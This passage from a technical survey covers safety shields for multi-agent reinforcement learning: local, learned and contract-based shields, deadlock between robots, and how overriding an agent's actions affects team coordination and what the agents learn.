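*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses another way to give individual shields a memory. The designer describes safe behaviour in a small formal language, for example as a sequence of sets of states the team should pass through. A compiler turns this description into a global shield and then into a local shield for each agent. Each local shield keeps a list of the states the global shield might be in, updates it after every observation, and allows only actions that are safe for every state on the list.

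This can protect even agents whose observations never change. In the paper's example, two blind agents reach their targets by following a fixed sequence of three safe joint states. Each local shield only has to count the steps. A shield that used only the current observation would have to allow the same actions at every step, so it could not follow the sequence.

The researchers compared two descriptions on small, crowded grids, where the agents chose randomly among their allowed actions. The cautious description only required the next state to be safe. The permissive one also distinguished situations by what the agents jointly observed, so the shield had to account for fewer possibilities at once. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, the permissive description gave the following results.

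| Agents | How far they see | Runs in which all reached their targets | Runs in which the shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 cells | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, two agents collided in 72.7 per cent of runs and three agents in 96.9 per cent. Both shields prevented all collisions. The cautious shield always had an action available, but under it two agents reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs and three agents in less than 1 per cent.

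The absence of collisions is less reassuring where the permissive shield often failed to offer an action, because a physical robot still has to do something when the shield cannot identify a safe one. With three agents that saw one cell ahead, such failures were more common than successes.

### Learning the sets without a model

All these methods need a model of the environment. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) drops this requirement but again assumes that every agent observes the full state. The method trains a neural network to give each of agent i's actions a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1. The agent may take any action that scores above 0.5.

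The agents' experience only shows whether a joint action was safe, so the method combines the individual scores into a joint score:

F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

Training moves the joint score F towards 1 for joint actions that were safe and towards 0 for those that caused a violation. F is never smaller than the lowest individual score, so if an unsafe joint action has a low F, at least one agent's action also has a low score, and that agent's shield blocks it. If (right, left) makes blue and orange collide in cell 3, the network has to lower the score of blue's move, orange's move or both. The formula does not determine which, so who gives way depends on what the network learns.

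D is a separate learned score for the joint action. It lets the network mark a combination such as (left, left) as safe even when one agent's set excludes it. The method also divides each agent's scores by that agent's highest score, so every agent has an action that scores 1.

Melcer and colleagues tested this on a grid map and on a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen. By the end of training, shielded agents took no unsafe actions in either task. In the kitchen, they earned nearly as much reward as unshielded agents, who kept colliding until late in training. Agents given a large collision penalty instead of a shield did not learn a useful policy.

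The learned shield has to learn from violations before it can prevent them, so it does not protect the agents early in training. It also assumes that every state has at least one safe action. Agents with momentum can reach states where a crash is inevitable, so the network would have to learn which states those are.

### Relying on agents earlier in an order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* avoids computing a centralised shield by giving each agent its own, which covers only the variables that agent observes. Agents can rely on guarantees from their teammates.

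One example is a platoon of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Learned policies control cars 1 to 9, and the environment controls car 10. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. For most of the cars, no individual shield can guarantee that the gap ahead stays within these limits. Car 2, for example, cannot stop car 1 from hitting it from behind, and a damaged car comes to a standstill and can no longer control the gap ahead.

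The solution is to let car 2 assume that car 1 will not hit it. Car 1 has no car behind it, so it can guarantee this without relying on the other cars. With that guarantee, car 2 can make its own, which car 3 can use, and so on up the platoon. In general, agent i guarantees its safety property φᵢ on the assumption that φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ hold. To compute agent i's shield, the method removes all behaviour that these guarantees exclude, keeps only the variables agent i observes, and solves an ordinary safety game.

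The argument is sound because each guarantee depends only on earlier ones. Agent 1's guarantee needs no assumptions, agent 2's depends only on agent 1's, and so on. If two agents' guarantees relied on each other, the argument would be circular. The designer has to supply the guarantees and their order, which the paper describes as an art.

Individual shields take much less time to compute than a centralised one. With three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the individual shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in the larger platoon could use a copy of it.

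A second case study modeled a chemical plant with ten storage tanks. Each agent controls the flows into one tank but cannot stop other units from drawing on it. No tank may overflow, and tanks 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run empty. The agent at tank 9 cannot keep its tank from running empty on its own because its outside supplier delivers too little. The designer therefore added a requirement that every tank stay above zero, so that later agents could rely on the tanks supplying them not to run empty. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

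### Training the agents one after another

The guarantees can also simplify learning by removing dependencies between agents. One agent depends on another if the other's actions can change what the first is likely to observe. In an unshielded platoon, a car depends on the car behind it, which might crash into it. The shields prevent such crashes, so each car depends only on traffic ahead.

Cascading learning uses this. It first trains an agent that depends on no other agent and fixes its policy, then moves on to an agent that depends only on those already trained. In the platoon, car 9 learns first, then car 8, and so on towards the back. This is the reverse of the order in which the cars rely on one another's guarantees. Each car trains behind cars that already use the policies they will have on the road, and each learning problem involves only a few variables.

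However, each agent minimises only its own cost. If each step finds a unique best policy, no agent's cost can be reduced without raising another's, but the team's total cost may still be higher than necessary. For example, a car near the front might keep a tight gap by changing speed often, even though steadier driving would help all the cars behind it.

In the platoon experiment, a car's cost was the sum of its gaps to the car ahead over 100 seconds. Under the individual shields, random actions gave an average total cost of 71,871. Training one policy to control all the cars improved on this only slightly, whereas cascading learning reduced the cost to as little as 26,435. The two training methods used the same shields, learning algorithm and total number of training episodes, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. In the chemical plant, cascading learning reached a cost of 172, against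 292 for a single policy.

The experiments also included unshielded agents trained with MAPPO, a common deep-learning method in which the agents share a critic during training. In the platoon, MAPPO's cost often exceeded 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe states. Its best policy had a cost of 16,854, lower than that of cascading learning, but achieved this by driving very close to the car ahead, at the risk of a crash. In the plant, MAPPO's best cost was 291. These comparisons are harder to interpret because they change the learning algorithm as well as remove the shield.

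### Does such a shield override only one agent?

At run time, an individual shield changes only its own agent's action, replacing it with one from that agent's allowed set. Every combination of allowed actions is safe, so the teammates do not have to react and the change cannot start a cascade. MAMPS, by contrast, has to check for cascades at every step.

The drawback is that the shield blocks actions because of what teammates might do, even when they do something else. If there is one free cell between blue and orange, and blue has right of way, orange may never move left, even though the move would be harmless in two of three cases, when blue stays or retreats. If both agents proposed actions at random, a centralised shield would intervene in one step out of nine, and orange's own shield would intervene in three out of nine.

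Each individual shield overrides only one agent, but several shields can intervene in the same step. When blue and orange are side by side, each may only stay or retreat. If they propose to move towards each other, both shields replace their agent's action, whereas a centralised shield could restore safety by making just one agent retreat.

An override also doesn't mean that the agent's proposal would have caused a violation. The individual shields never check the joint action, so they don't identify a flagged agent. In the platoon, each shield must leave room for the car ahead to brake as hard as it can, even if that car's learned policy would never do so.

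Agents can stay safe without communicating only if every agent follows its shield, a condition Tripakis and Amato state explicitly. If orange's shield fails and orange enters cell 3 just as blue uses its right of way, they collide, even though blue took an action its shield allowed.

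## What does a per-agent override cost the team's coordination?

Shields that work without communication between agents forbid some joint actions that would have been safe, because no agent knows what its teammates are about to do. A team can also lose reward at run time when an override changes one agent's action and its teammates act as if nothing had changed. Over many steps, overrides can leave agents blocking each other or make the same agent give way every time.

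### Safe moves that no agent may make alone

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the loss of safe moves with a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be robots at a bridge that can carry one robot at a time, where 1 means driving onto it and 0 means waiting. The team earns the most from (1, 0), in which robot 1 crosses while robot 2 waits.

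A central shield allows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the team can make its best move. If each robot has its own shield instead, each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Neither robot is allowed to cross, because the other might cross too. Only (0, 0) is left, so neither robot ever gets across.

Melcer and colleagues' independent action sets are less strict, because they give one robot right of way. But their algorithm orders the agents without considering the reward, so if robot 2 comes first, the team loses the higher-reward move.

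Independent sets can never offer both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same situation, because they would then also allow (1, 1).

### Promises that agents can rely on

Adalat and colleagues let the reward influence which robot may cross. Their method uses contracts, each made up of one promise, or local obligation, per agent. On the bridge, robot 2 could promise always to wait, and robot 1's shield could then let robot 1 cross.

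In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents also rely on one another's guarantees, but only in a fixed order that rules out circular arguments. Adalat and colleagues do without the order by checking all the promises together:

1. List every combination of an environment state and a record of how far each agent has kept its promise.
2. Delete the combinations in which an agent has already broken its promise.
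3. Delete any combination that has no safe choice of action sets. A choice is safe if every joint action it allows leads only to combinations still on the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

The final list is a fixed point, so another pass would not change it. A contract passes if the starting state is still on the list and the promises together imply the team's safety rule. Each agent's shield then allows the actions in that agent's set.

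Agents can rely on each other here because the argument works one time step at a time. If all promises hold now, they will still hold after any joint action the shields allow, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. No agent's promise depends on future good behaviour by a teammate that the check has not already covered.

Several contracts may pass the check, and some may allow a higher return than others. Adalat and colleagues choose among them during training with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which options have the best payoffs by trying them repeatedly. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the bandit records their average return. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the best recent average, usually after adding a bonus for contracts it has rarely tried lately. Older results count for less because the agents'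 policies keep changing. Trying a bad contract lowers the return but doesn't make the agents less safe, because every contract has passed the check and the team switches only between episodes.

The bandit does not maximize the number of actions a contract allows, because a large action set may contain many useless actions and still exclude the one the team needs. A stricter contract can also make coordination easier to learn, because it limits what a teammate might do.

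### Holding a door open

One of the test tasks, Pressure Plate, shows why promises can be necessary. A runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while a particular teammate, the holder, stands on a pressure plate. The safety rule requires that, until the runner reaches the goal, it always has an open way back through any door it has entered or passed.

The runner cannot enforce this rule alone, since a holder might step off its plate, which would shut the door. No set of ordinary individual shields can enforce the rule and still let the task start, so the comparison agents use a more cautious shield that keeps the runner away from both doors. The runner is then safe but can never finish. The contract requires each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

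Two other tasks have the same difficulty. In Connector, agents lay paths across a grid, and one agent has a reserved route but cannot force the other off it. In the warehouse task RWARE, an empty robot must make way for a loaded one in a queue, so both may have to choose compatible moves at the same time. The table lists all six tasks.

| Task | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts that passed | Ordinary individual shields possible? |
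|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent attempts a load that fails | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE | Empty robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | No |

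Adalat and colleagues compared eight algorithm variants without shields, five with conventional shields and two with contracts. Where conventional individual shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields. Their reward approached that of a shielded team under central control, which can coordinate every move. Training with contracts took about as long as with conventional shields, not counting the time to build the collection of contracts.

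These results come from three runs per setting, and the rewards are reported only as curves. None of the 15 variants used Melcer and colleagues' decomposition, which would have been a stronger comparison than shields that guard against every possible teammate. The bandit also had little choice. Only one contract passed in Pressure Plate, and in each task the researchers kept at most two contracts that required more than the team's own safety rule.

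The safety guarantee requires a finite model that is exact for everything relevant to safety. Each agent must also be able to work out its allowed actions from its observations. The search covers only short promises, such as a single condition that must always hold, and it stops after a set number of candidates. If a contract in the collection permits the best safe policy, the team can in principle achieve the best safe return. But there is no proof that the bandit will converge to that contract or that the agents will learn that policy under it.

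### When an override breaks a teammate's plan

Even if the shields don't forbid anything useful in advance, an override can disrupt a plan while the agents carry it out. Suppose two robots have to lift a crate together, and a failed attempt carries a 1-point penalty. Just before they lift, a shield makes one of them step back to avoid a third robot. The other lifts alone and fails. Lifting was safe, but it made sense only if both robots did it.

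The shield could prevent the failed lift by broadcasting the override before any robot moves, so that the second robot can wait. This requires an extra exchange of messages within the time step. The second robot may also fail to respond correctly if its policy never received such a message in training.

If the second robot can observe its partner, it will notice the change without a message, but only after the lift fails. Observation therefore helps most when an override affects a plan over many steps. A robot that sees its partner waiting at a door can slow down long before it reaches the door.

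A central controller can replan for the whole team once it has information on which action the shield changed. To do so, it would have to change the second robot's action, which is harmless but has become pointless. This conflicts with minimal interference, which requires the shield to leave that action alone as long as it is safe.

Without messages or a view of its partner, a robot can still simulate what the partner is probably doing. In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) call this imaginary play. When communication fails, each agent keeps simulated copies of its teammates, starting from their last known states. It picks a joint action for the simulated team, carries out its own part and advances the copies to their next simulated states. When communication returns, it corrects the copies. But the copies follow the joint policy, so the simulation will not account for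 an override unless it also includes the shield.

### How much do broken expectations cost?

I know of no result here that measures this cost on its own, so the evidence comes from experiments on related failures.

 

Karabag and colleagues tested how losing communication affects two simulated robots that must reach their targets without coming too close to each other. Each robot could take a short route through a shared valley or a longer one beside a lake, where a slip meant failure. The baseline policy sent both robots through the valley, where they had to take turns. It succeeded with probability 0.99 when the robots could communicate and 0.82 when they had to rely on imaginary play instead.

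A second policy, optimised to make the robots less dependent on each other, sent them through different valleys. It succeeded with probability 0.97 with or without communication. The policy gave up two percentage points of success under normal conditions but avoided a 17-point loss when communication failed.

The researchers measure dependence by total correlation, C = H(X¹) + … + H(Xᴺ) − H(X). Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, Xⁱ is the path of agent i, and X is the joint path. C is zero if the agents' paths are independent. They prove that the probability of success without communication is at least

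v − √(1 − e^(−C)),

where v is the probability with full communication. For C = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is at most about 10 percentage points. For C = 1, it is at most 80, which is hardly a guarantee. A policy with low C should also suffer less when a shield overrides a teammate, because each agent's success depends less on what the others do. But the experiment did not test this. The robots lost information about each other, while each still carried out the actions it chose.

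A breakdown is closer to an override because the teammate actually stops following its policy. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a task in which two agents must touch separate buttons. Agents trained with QMIX, a common method for cooperative teams, each learned to touch the nearest button. When one agent broke down, the other touched its own button and then wandered, because it could not observe that its partner had failed. An agent that had experienced such breakdowns in training touched both buttons. Unlike a breakdown, which lasts for the rest of the episode, a shield's override may last only a single step.

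Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, simulated a teammate that brakes unexpectedly. Two robots approach a junction of narrow corridors, and a central controller continually recalculates both robots' accelerations from their current states. Robot 1 normally goes first. When it develops a fault 10 metres from the junction and brakes as hard as it can, robot 2 stops giving way and crosses first. If robot 1 stops inside the junction, robot 2 waits at the edge. Replanning therefore let robot 2 cross when the junction was clear, but the demonstration used only two robots and included no comparison with a robot 2 that failed to detect the fault.

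Experiments with learned pathfinding policies do include real overrides, but they mix several effects. For example, *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* reports that the ranking of policies changes under a shield called CS-PIBT. On maps with random obstacles, the policy MAPF-GPT-85M had the highest success rate with this shield, and HMAGAT solved the fewest problems. The ranking may change because some policies cope better than others when teammates deviate from their plans, but the shield also resolves conflicts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

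A direct test would keep the policies and overrides the same and vary only whether teammates learn of an override before they act, one step later or never. The differences in return would show how much return the team loses when teammates expect an action that has been overridden.

### Agents that block each other for good

If a shield only freezes agents whose moves conflict, those agents may also propose the same moves at every step and stay frozen. The team can then lose its whole return without a single collision.

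*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* measures how often this kind of shield prevents a team from finishing. The researchers ran a trained policy called MAGAT on a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles in a tenth of the cells. They compared three ways of handling collisions: freezing the colliding agents, using CS-PIBT to resolve conflicts by priority, and combining CS-PIBT with LaCAM, a central search that can backtrack when the whole team gets stuck. The table shows the share of problems each method solved.

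| Agents | Freezing | CS-PIBT | CS-PIBT with LaCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 87% |
| 300 | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

The policy was the same throughout, so the differences come from how the software handled conflicts. With 200 agents, which fill about a fifth of the free cells, the team never finished under freezing. In crowded areas, mainly the agents at the edge could move, and those inside had to wait for them. Agents resting at their goals also blocked others.

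CS-PIBT can still produce a livelock, in which agents keep moving but make no progress. When it always tried each agent's most probable action first, pairs of agents often moved back and forth between the same few positions. Choosing the order of actions at random, with probable actions more likely to come first, reduced these loops and solved more problems. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) instead keeps a memory of the team's past arrangements. If the shield proposes one of them again, the algorithm temporarily forbids an action responsible for it and queries the policy and shield for a different arrangement before any agent moves.

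In Flatland, one of the six tasks in Adalat and colleagues' experiments, deadlock counts as a safety violation. When two trains meet on a single track, a contract can require one to yield. A safety property can rule out deadlock because it is an identifiable bad event, whereas a rule that every agent must eventually arrive would not be a safety property.

### Filters that stop robots short of their goals

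Standstill also occurs with continuous actions. A safety filter with equal weights brings two robots driving straight at each other at 1 m/s almost to a stop, as in the earlier example on a line. If each robot's goal is directly behind the other robot, they stay there even in open space, because neither proposes any sideways movement and the filter can keep them apart without adding any.

In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe this kind of deadlock as a balance of forces in which every robot's pull towards its goal is cancelled by the push from the safety constraints. They prove that such states exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are as close as the rules permit. Their decentralised algorithm for resolving deadlock worked in simulations with two and three robots and on real Khepera-IV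 robots. The difficulty of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

A little noise can be enough to break the head-on deadlock. The filter removes only the part of each robot's motion along the line between them. If that line is tilted by 1 degree from their direction of travel, each robot keeps a sideways speed of about 0.017 m/s, and the tilt grows as they slide round each other. With a minimum distance of 1 metre, they would be side by side after about 2.4 seconds.

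Noise does not help with every deadlock. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can create stable unwanted equilibria, which are resting points that draw the system back after a small disturbance. A filter can also make the system circle forever or drift away without limit. These problems can occur even if the controller would reach its target from any starting point without the filter.

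Their remedy is to tune the controller and filter together. An optimiser simulates runs and penalises those that stay far from the target. It adjusts the controller, how quickly the safety margin may shrink, and how much the filter penalises corrections in each direction, which determines which way the filter pushes. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, the tuning removed stable unwanted equilibria while keeping the system safe. When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe region, some unwanted equilibrium may be unavoidable, and the best outcome is then a single unstable one. The method covers one linear system with a linear controller, so it does not directly solve the problem for a team of learned policies.

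Robots can also break a symmetrical conflict by changing speed. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023), one robot speeds up and the other slows down until their speeds reach a chosen ratio. If the ratio is two to one and the robots approach at 1.1 and 1.0 m/s, the smallest change that achieves it raises the first robot's speed to 1.28 m/s and lowers the second's to 0.64 m/s, so the first passes ahead. Acceleration limits can make the required change impossible. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when the robots need to resolve a deadlock, so they can focus on their task the rest of the time.

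### Who keeps giving way?

Most ways of breaking a deadlock favour one agent. Rostomyan and colleagues make this preference explicit in a yielding matrix. Its entries q₁₂ and q₂₁ determine which of two robots goes first. Besides the usual cost of departing from the robots' proposals, their controller minimises a cost that includes the term

u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the accelerations and u_m, which is negative, is the strongest possible braking. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to go first.

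Unequal weights on corrections cannot do this in advance, because they have no effect until the robots' proposals conflict with a safety constraint. The yielding matrix influences the robots from the start. In one simulation, both robots started from rest 30 metres from the junction, with q₁₂ = 2 and q₂₁ = 1. The published settings give initial accelerations of 3.0 and about 2.9 m/s², and robot 2 doesn't slow down much until it is near the junction. Swapping the values of q₁₂ and q₂₁ reversed the order in which the robots crossed. Giving yielding more weight made the second robot arrive later.

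The matrix also rules out a complete standstill when one robot has priority over each of the others. Once all robots have stopped, the safety constraint no longer limits their accelerations in this model. If every robot wants to move, the controller gives at least one of them a positive acceleration. The proof does not limit how long any robot has to wait, and if the designer never changes the matrix, the top-ranked robot keeps its advantage at every encounter.

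Priorities can change as the task progresses. In the tests of CS-PIBT, agents far from their goals started with high priority, and an agent's priority fell to zero when it arrived. An agent that had arrived therefore had to make way for those still travelling, even if it then had to return to its goal. This puts more of the burden on agents that have arrived, but it does not ensure that the travelling agents share delays equally.

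Contracts can also burden one agent more than another. In Pressure Plate, the holders have to stay at the doors while the runner goes on to the goal. They lose little by waiting because their own rewards encourage them to stand on the plates. If they had tasks elsewhere, the same contract could make them lose most of their return. Adalat and colleagues' bandit scores a contract by the average return over all agents, so a contract that shared the waiting would score the same as one that put it all on one agent if the total return were the same.

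The experiments with yielding, priorities and contracts report success, travel time or team reward, but none measures how evenly the agents share the burden. To measure that, a designer would have to record each agent's overrides and waiting time separately, since team return can be high even when one agent almost never gets to move.

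## What do agents learn when their actions are replaced?

An override changes both what an agent does at that step and the data it learns from. After every step, a learning algorithm records a transition (s, a, r, s′), made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If orange proposes to move left and the shield makes it stay, the designer has to decide whether to record the proposed action, the executed action, or both.

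Melcer and colleagues train agents on both the executed transition (s, ā, r, s′), where ā is the replacement action, and a synthetic transition (s, a, r + r_p, s′). The synthetic transition pairs the proposed action a with the outcome of the replacement and adds a penalty r_p to the reward. In the grid experiments, r_p was −10, a third of the penalty unshielded agents received for a collision.

### A value table for one unsafe move

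Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor and orange is in cell 4. Orange's goal is the left end. It uses independent Q-learning and chooses its actions without information about blue's next action. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If orange stays, it reaches a state worth 50, so staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. If orange moves left as blue moves out of the way, it reaches a state worth 60, so the move is worth 53. If blue stays, moving left causes a collision, which carries a penalty of 30 and ends the episode. The shield prevents the collision by making orange stay.

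The table shows the value that orange learns for "left". Staying is worth 44 in every case.

| What orange learns from | Blue always stays | Blue stays 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real collisions, no shield | −30 | 19.8 |
| Proposed action only | 44 | 49.4 |
| Executed action only | No data | 53 |
| Both, with a penalty of 10 | 34 | 45.4 |

If orange stores only the actions it proposes, it learns the same value for the unsafe move as for staying, because the shield replaces that move with staying. If blue sometimes moves away, proposing "left" gets a higher value than staying, because it sometimes advances orange one cell and is otherwise no worse than staying.

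Storing only executed actions means that every record of "left" comes from a step at which blue had moved away, because the shield replaced the move at all other steps. Orange therefore learns the value of a successful move but nothing about the danger. If blue always stays, there are no records of "left", so a table keeps its initial value for the move and a neural network estimates the value from similar situations.

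With both records and a penalty, "left" is worth 10 less than staying if the shield always overrides it, so orange learns to stay. But if blue stays only some of the time, orange keeps proposing "left" until blue stays about 47 per cent of the time. An agent that experienced real collisions would stop at about 11 per cent. The penalty would have to be 74, the difference between 44 and −30, to make orange equally cautious.

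Whether this matters depends on how long the shield stays. Proposing "left" is a reasonable gamble if the shield is permanent, but the same policy would crash often without it. Melcer and colleagues tested their agents with the shields used in training, so the absence of collisions doesn't show how the agents would behave without them.

### When many proposals become one action

Continuous actions make this problem worse. A filter that picks the nearest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same executed action, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. If a filter limits an agent to 0.25 m/s, proposals of 0.3 and 1 m/s both become 0.25, with the same reward and the same next state. A critic trained on the proposed actions should give both the same value. Many policies learn by following the slope of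 the critic's values, and here the slope is zero, so the policy gets no signal to move its proposals back towards the safe range.

The designer can instead build the filter into the policy, so that the critic evaluates only safe actions and the learning signal passes back through the filter. But changing the proposal from 0.3 to 1 doesn't change the filter's output, so the signal disappears at the filter instead. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this design matched or beat the other. If a backup policy takes over completely, the executed action no longer depends on the proposal. Cao and colleagues point out that the agent then learns little about avoiding the next override.

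The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.0025 for the proposal of 0.3 m/s and 0.5625 for the proposal of 1 m/s, so the agent again has a gradient towards safer actions. A fixed penalty of 10 would be the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none.

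In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed that correcting unsafe actions generally disrupts Q-learning, and proposed a simple fix. They also gave adjustments that keep policy-gradient estimates unbiased. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained the critic on executed actions and separately penalised the policy for proposing actions outside the filter's limits. On two cart-pole tasks, their agents never violated a constraint and earned at least as much reward as unconstrained ones. On simulated walking robots, the filter often could not satisfy its own constraints.

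### What the teammates learn

In a team, one agent's override also enters the other agents' training data. In the crate example, the shield makes robot A step back, so robot B lifts alone and loses a point.

If a central critic records the proposed joint action, it learns that (lift, lift) loses a point, although the robots never lifted together. Because neural networks generalise between similar states, the critic may also undervalue lifting when nothing is in the way. Robot B learns its policy from this critic, so it may stop lifting even when its partner is ready.

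Recording (step back, lift) correctly teaches the critic that lifting fails when the partner steps back. But the critic's training targets usually include the value of the next joint action, which the algorithm samples from the current policies. If the shield would change that action, the target is based on a joint action the team will never take. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to pass every sampled joint action through the shield first. Gadipudi and colleagues calculate that this would require solving their filter's optimisation problem 8,192 times per environment step, which would take about three seconds.

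Melcer and colleagues' synthetic transition does not transfer directly to a central critic either. Penalizing the proposed joint action (lift, lift) would also lower the estimated value of robot B's lift. With independent learners, the penalty affects only robot A's estimates, but robot B still records losing a point for lifting. A designer could mark such steps in robot B's data so that the algorithm can leave them out or treat robot A's override as part of the situation.

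### Who should pay when a conflict has two causes?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalise the agent whose action the shield changed, but an arbitrary tie-break may decide which agent that is. A penalty that scales with the size of the correction can be just as misleading. If a filter's weights assign 90 per cent of the correction to one of two oncoming agents, a squared penalty for that agent is 81 times the other's, even if both proposed the same speed.

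Penalising both agents when they violate a shared constraint avoids this. Gadipudi and colleagues do so in their version of CBF-RL, an existing method that trains agents with a filter and penalises them for nearing its limits, so that they can later run without the filter. The drawback is that both agents may learn to hold back when one could have gone first.

A designer could instead test each agent's contribution by replacing its proposal with a safe default and leaving the other proposals unchanged. If blue stays and orange moves into it, making orange stay removes the conflict, so orange gets the penalty. If both try to enter the same free cell, stopping either one removes the conflict, so they share the penalty. If they are side by side and move towards each other, stopping only one doesn't remove the conflict, and they should again share the penalty. When the team has a fixed right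 of way, it makes more sense to penalize only the agent that should have yielded, so that agents learn the rule the shield enforces.

None of this works if the algorithm subtracts the penalty from a reward that the whole team shares, because that would also penalize a third robot at the other end of the map. The penalty has to go into a separate signal for each agent.

### An early guarantee for life without the shield

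Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, asked what an agent must learn to be safe once its shield is gone. Their method, SAILR, is for a single agent. It estimates the risk Q̄(s, a) of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and a backup policy μ controls it from then on. The backup policy takes over when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

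that is, when the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy by more than a threshold η. If the backup policy itself has a 5 per cent risk of failure in some state and η is 1 per cent, an action with a risk of 5.5 per cent passes. A fixed limit of 2 per cent would block both, even though taking over would hardly help.

While the backup policy steers the robot to safety, the learning algorithm treats the override as the end of the episode. It records the proposed action with a reward of −1 and no later rewards. Unlike orange's move, the unsafe proposal therefore gets no credit for the safe outcome.

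Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the learned policy's risk when it runs without the shield:

risk ≤ Q̄₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q̄₀ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start, σ allows for errors in the risk estimate, and ε measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. If all three errors are small, the policy is almost as safe as the backup policy. But they have to be very small, because with γ = 0.99, a threshold of only 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the bound.

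The agent may lose some reward because it can't explore beyond an override. If the best policy would trigger an override with probability P, the loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where γ is the discount factor. For P = 1 per cent and γ = 0.99, the first term is 2, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

The proof requires that every overridden action has an alternative in the same state that the shield would allow. Otherwise, the agent might do best by collecting rewards on the way to a state where an override is inevitable, then accepting the penalty. Wagener and colleagues seem to have seen this problem in a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule that predicted the height after the next action prevented all violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with a rule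 that predicted several steps ahead were consistently safe.

In a team, an agent may have no safe action because of what its teammates do. The agent caught between an oncoming robot and a stationary one had no safe speed, so no penalty could teach it a better choice in that state. Either it has to learn to avoid that state, or the oncoming robot has to learn to slow down.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

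Gadipudi and colleagues used a central safety filter while training teams of agents to cross a 10 by 10 metre arena, then removed the filter and all communication. In most tests, the agents started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, with obstacles in the middle. Some agents controlled their velocity directly, and others had inertia.

Their first comparison uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method in which the policy moves towards actions to which its critic assigns high values. The agents stored their proposals and received no penalty for overrides, as in the second row of orange's value table. Three agents with inertia, moving among four obstacles, never collided in training. Without the filter, they collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, although every agent reached its goal.

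CBF-RL, which used the same algorithm with added penalties, reduced collisions to 44 per cent, but only 11.4 per cent of agents reached their goals. At most 13 per cent reached them with the filter on, so the filter's absence doesn't explain the low figure. Every route through a crowded crossing comes close to some limit, so the penalties discouraged the agents from crossing at all.

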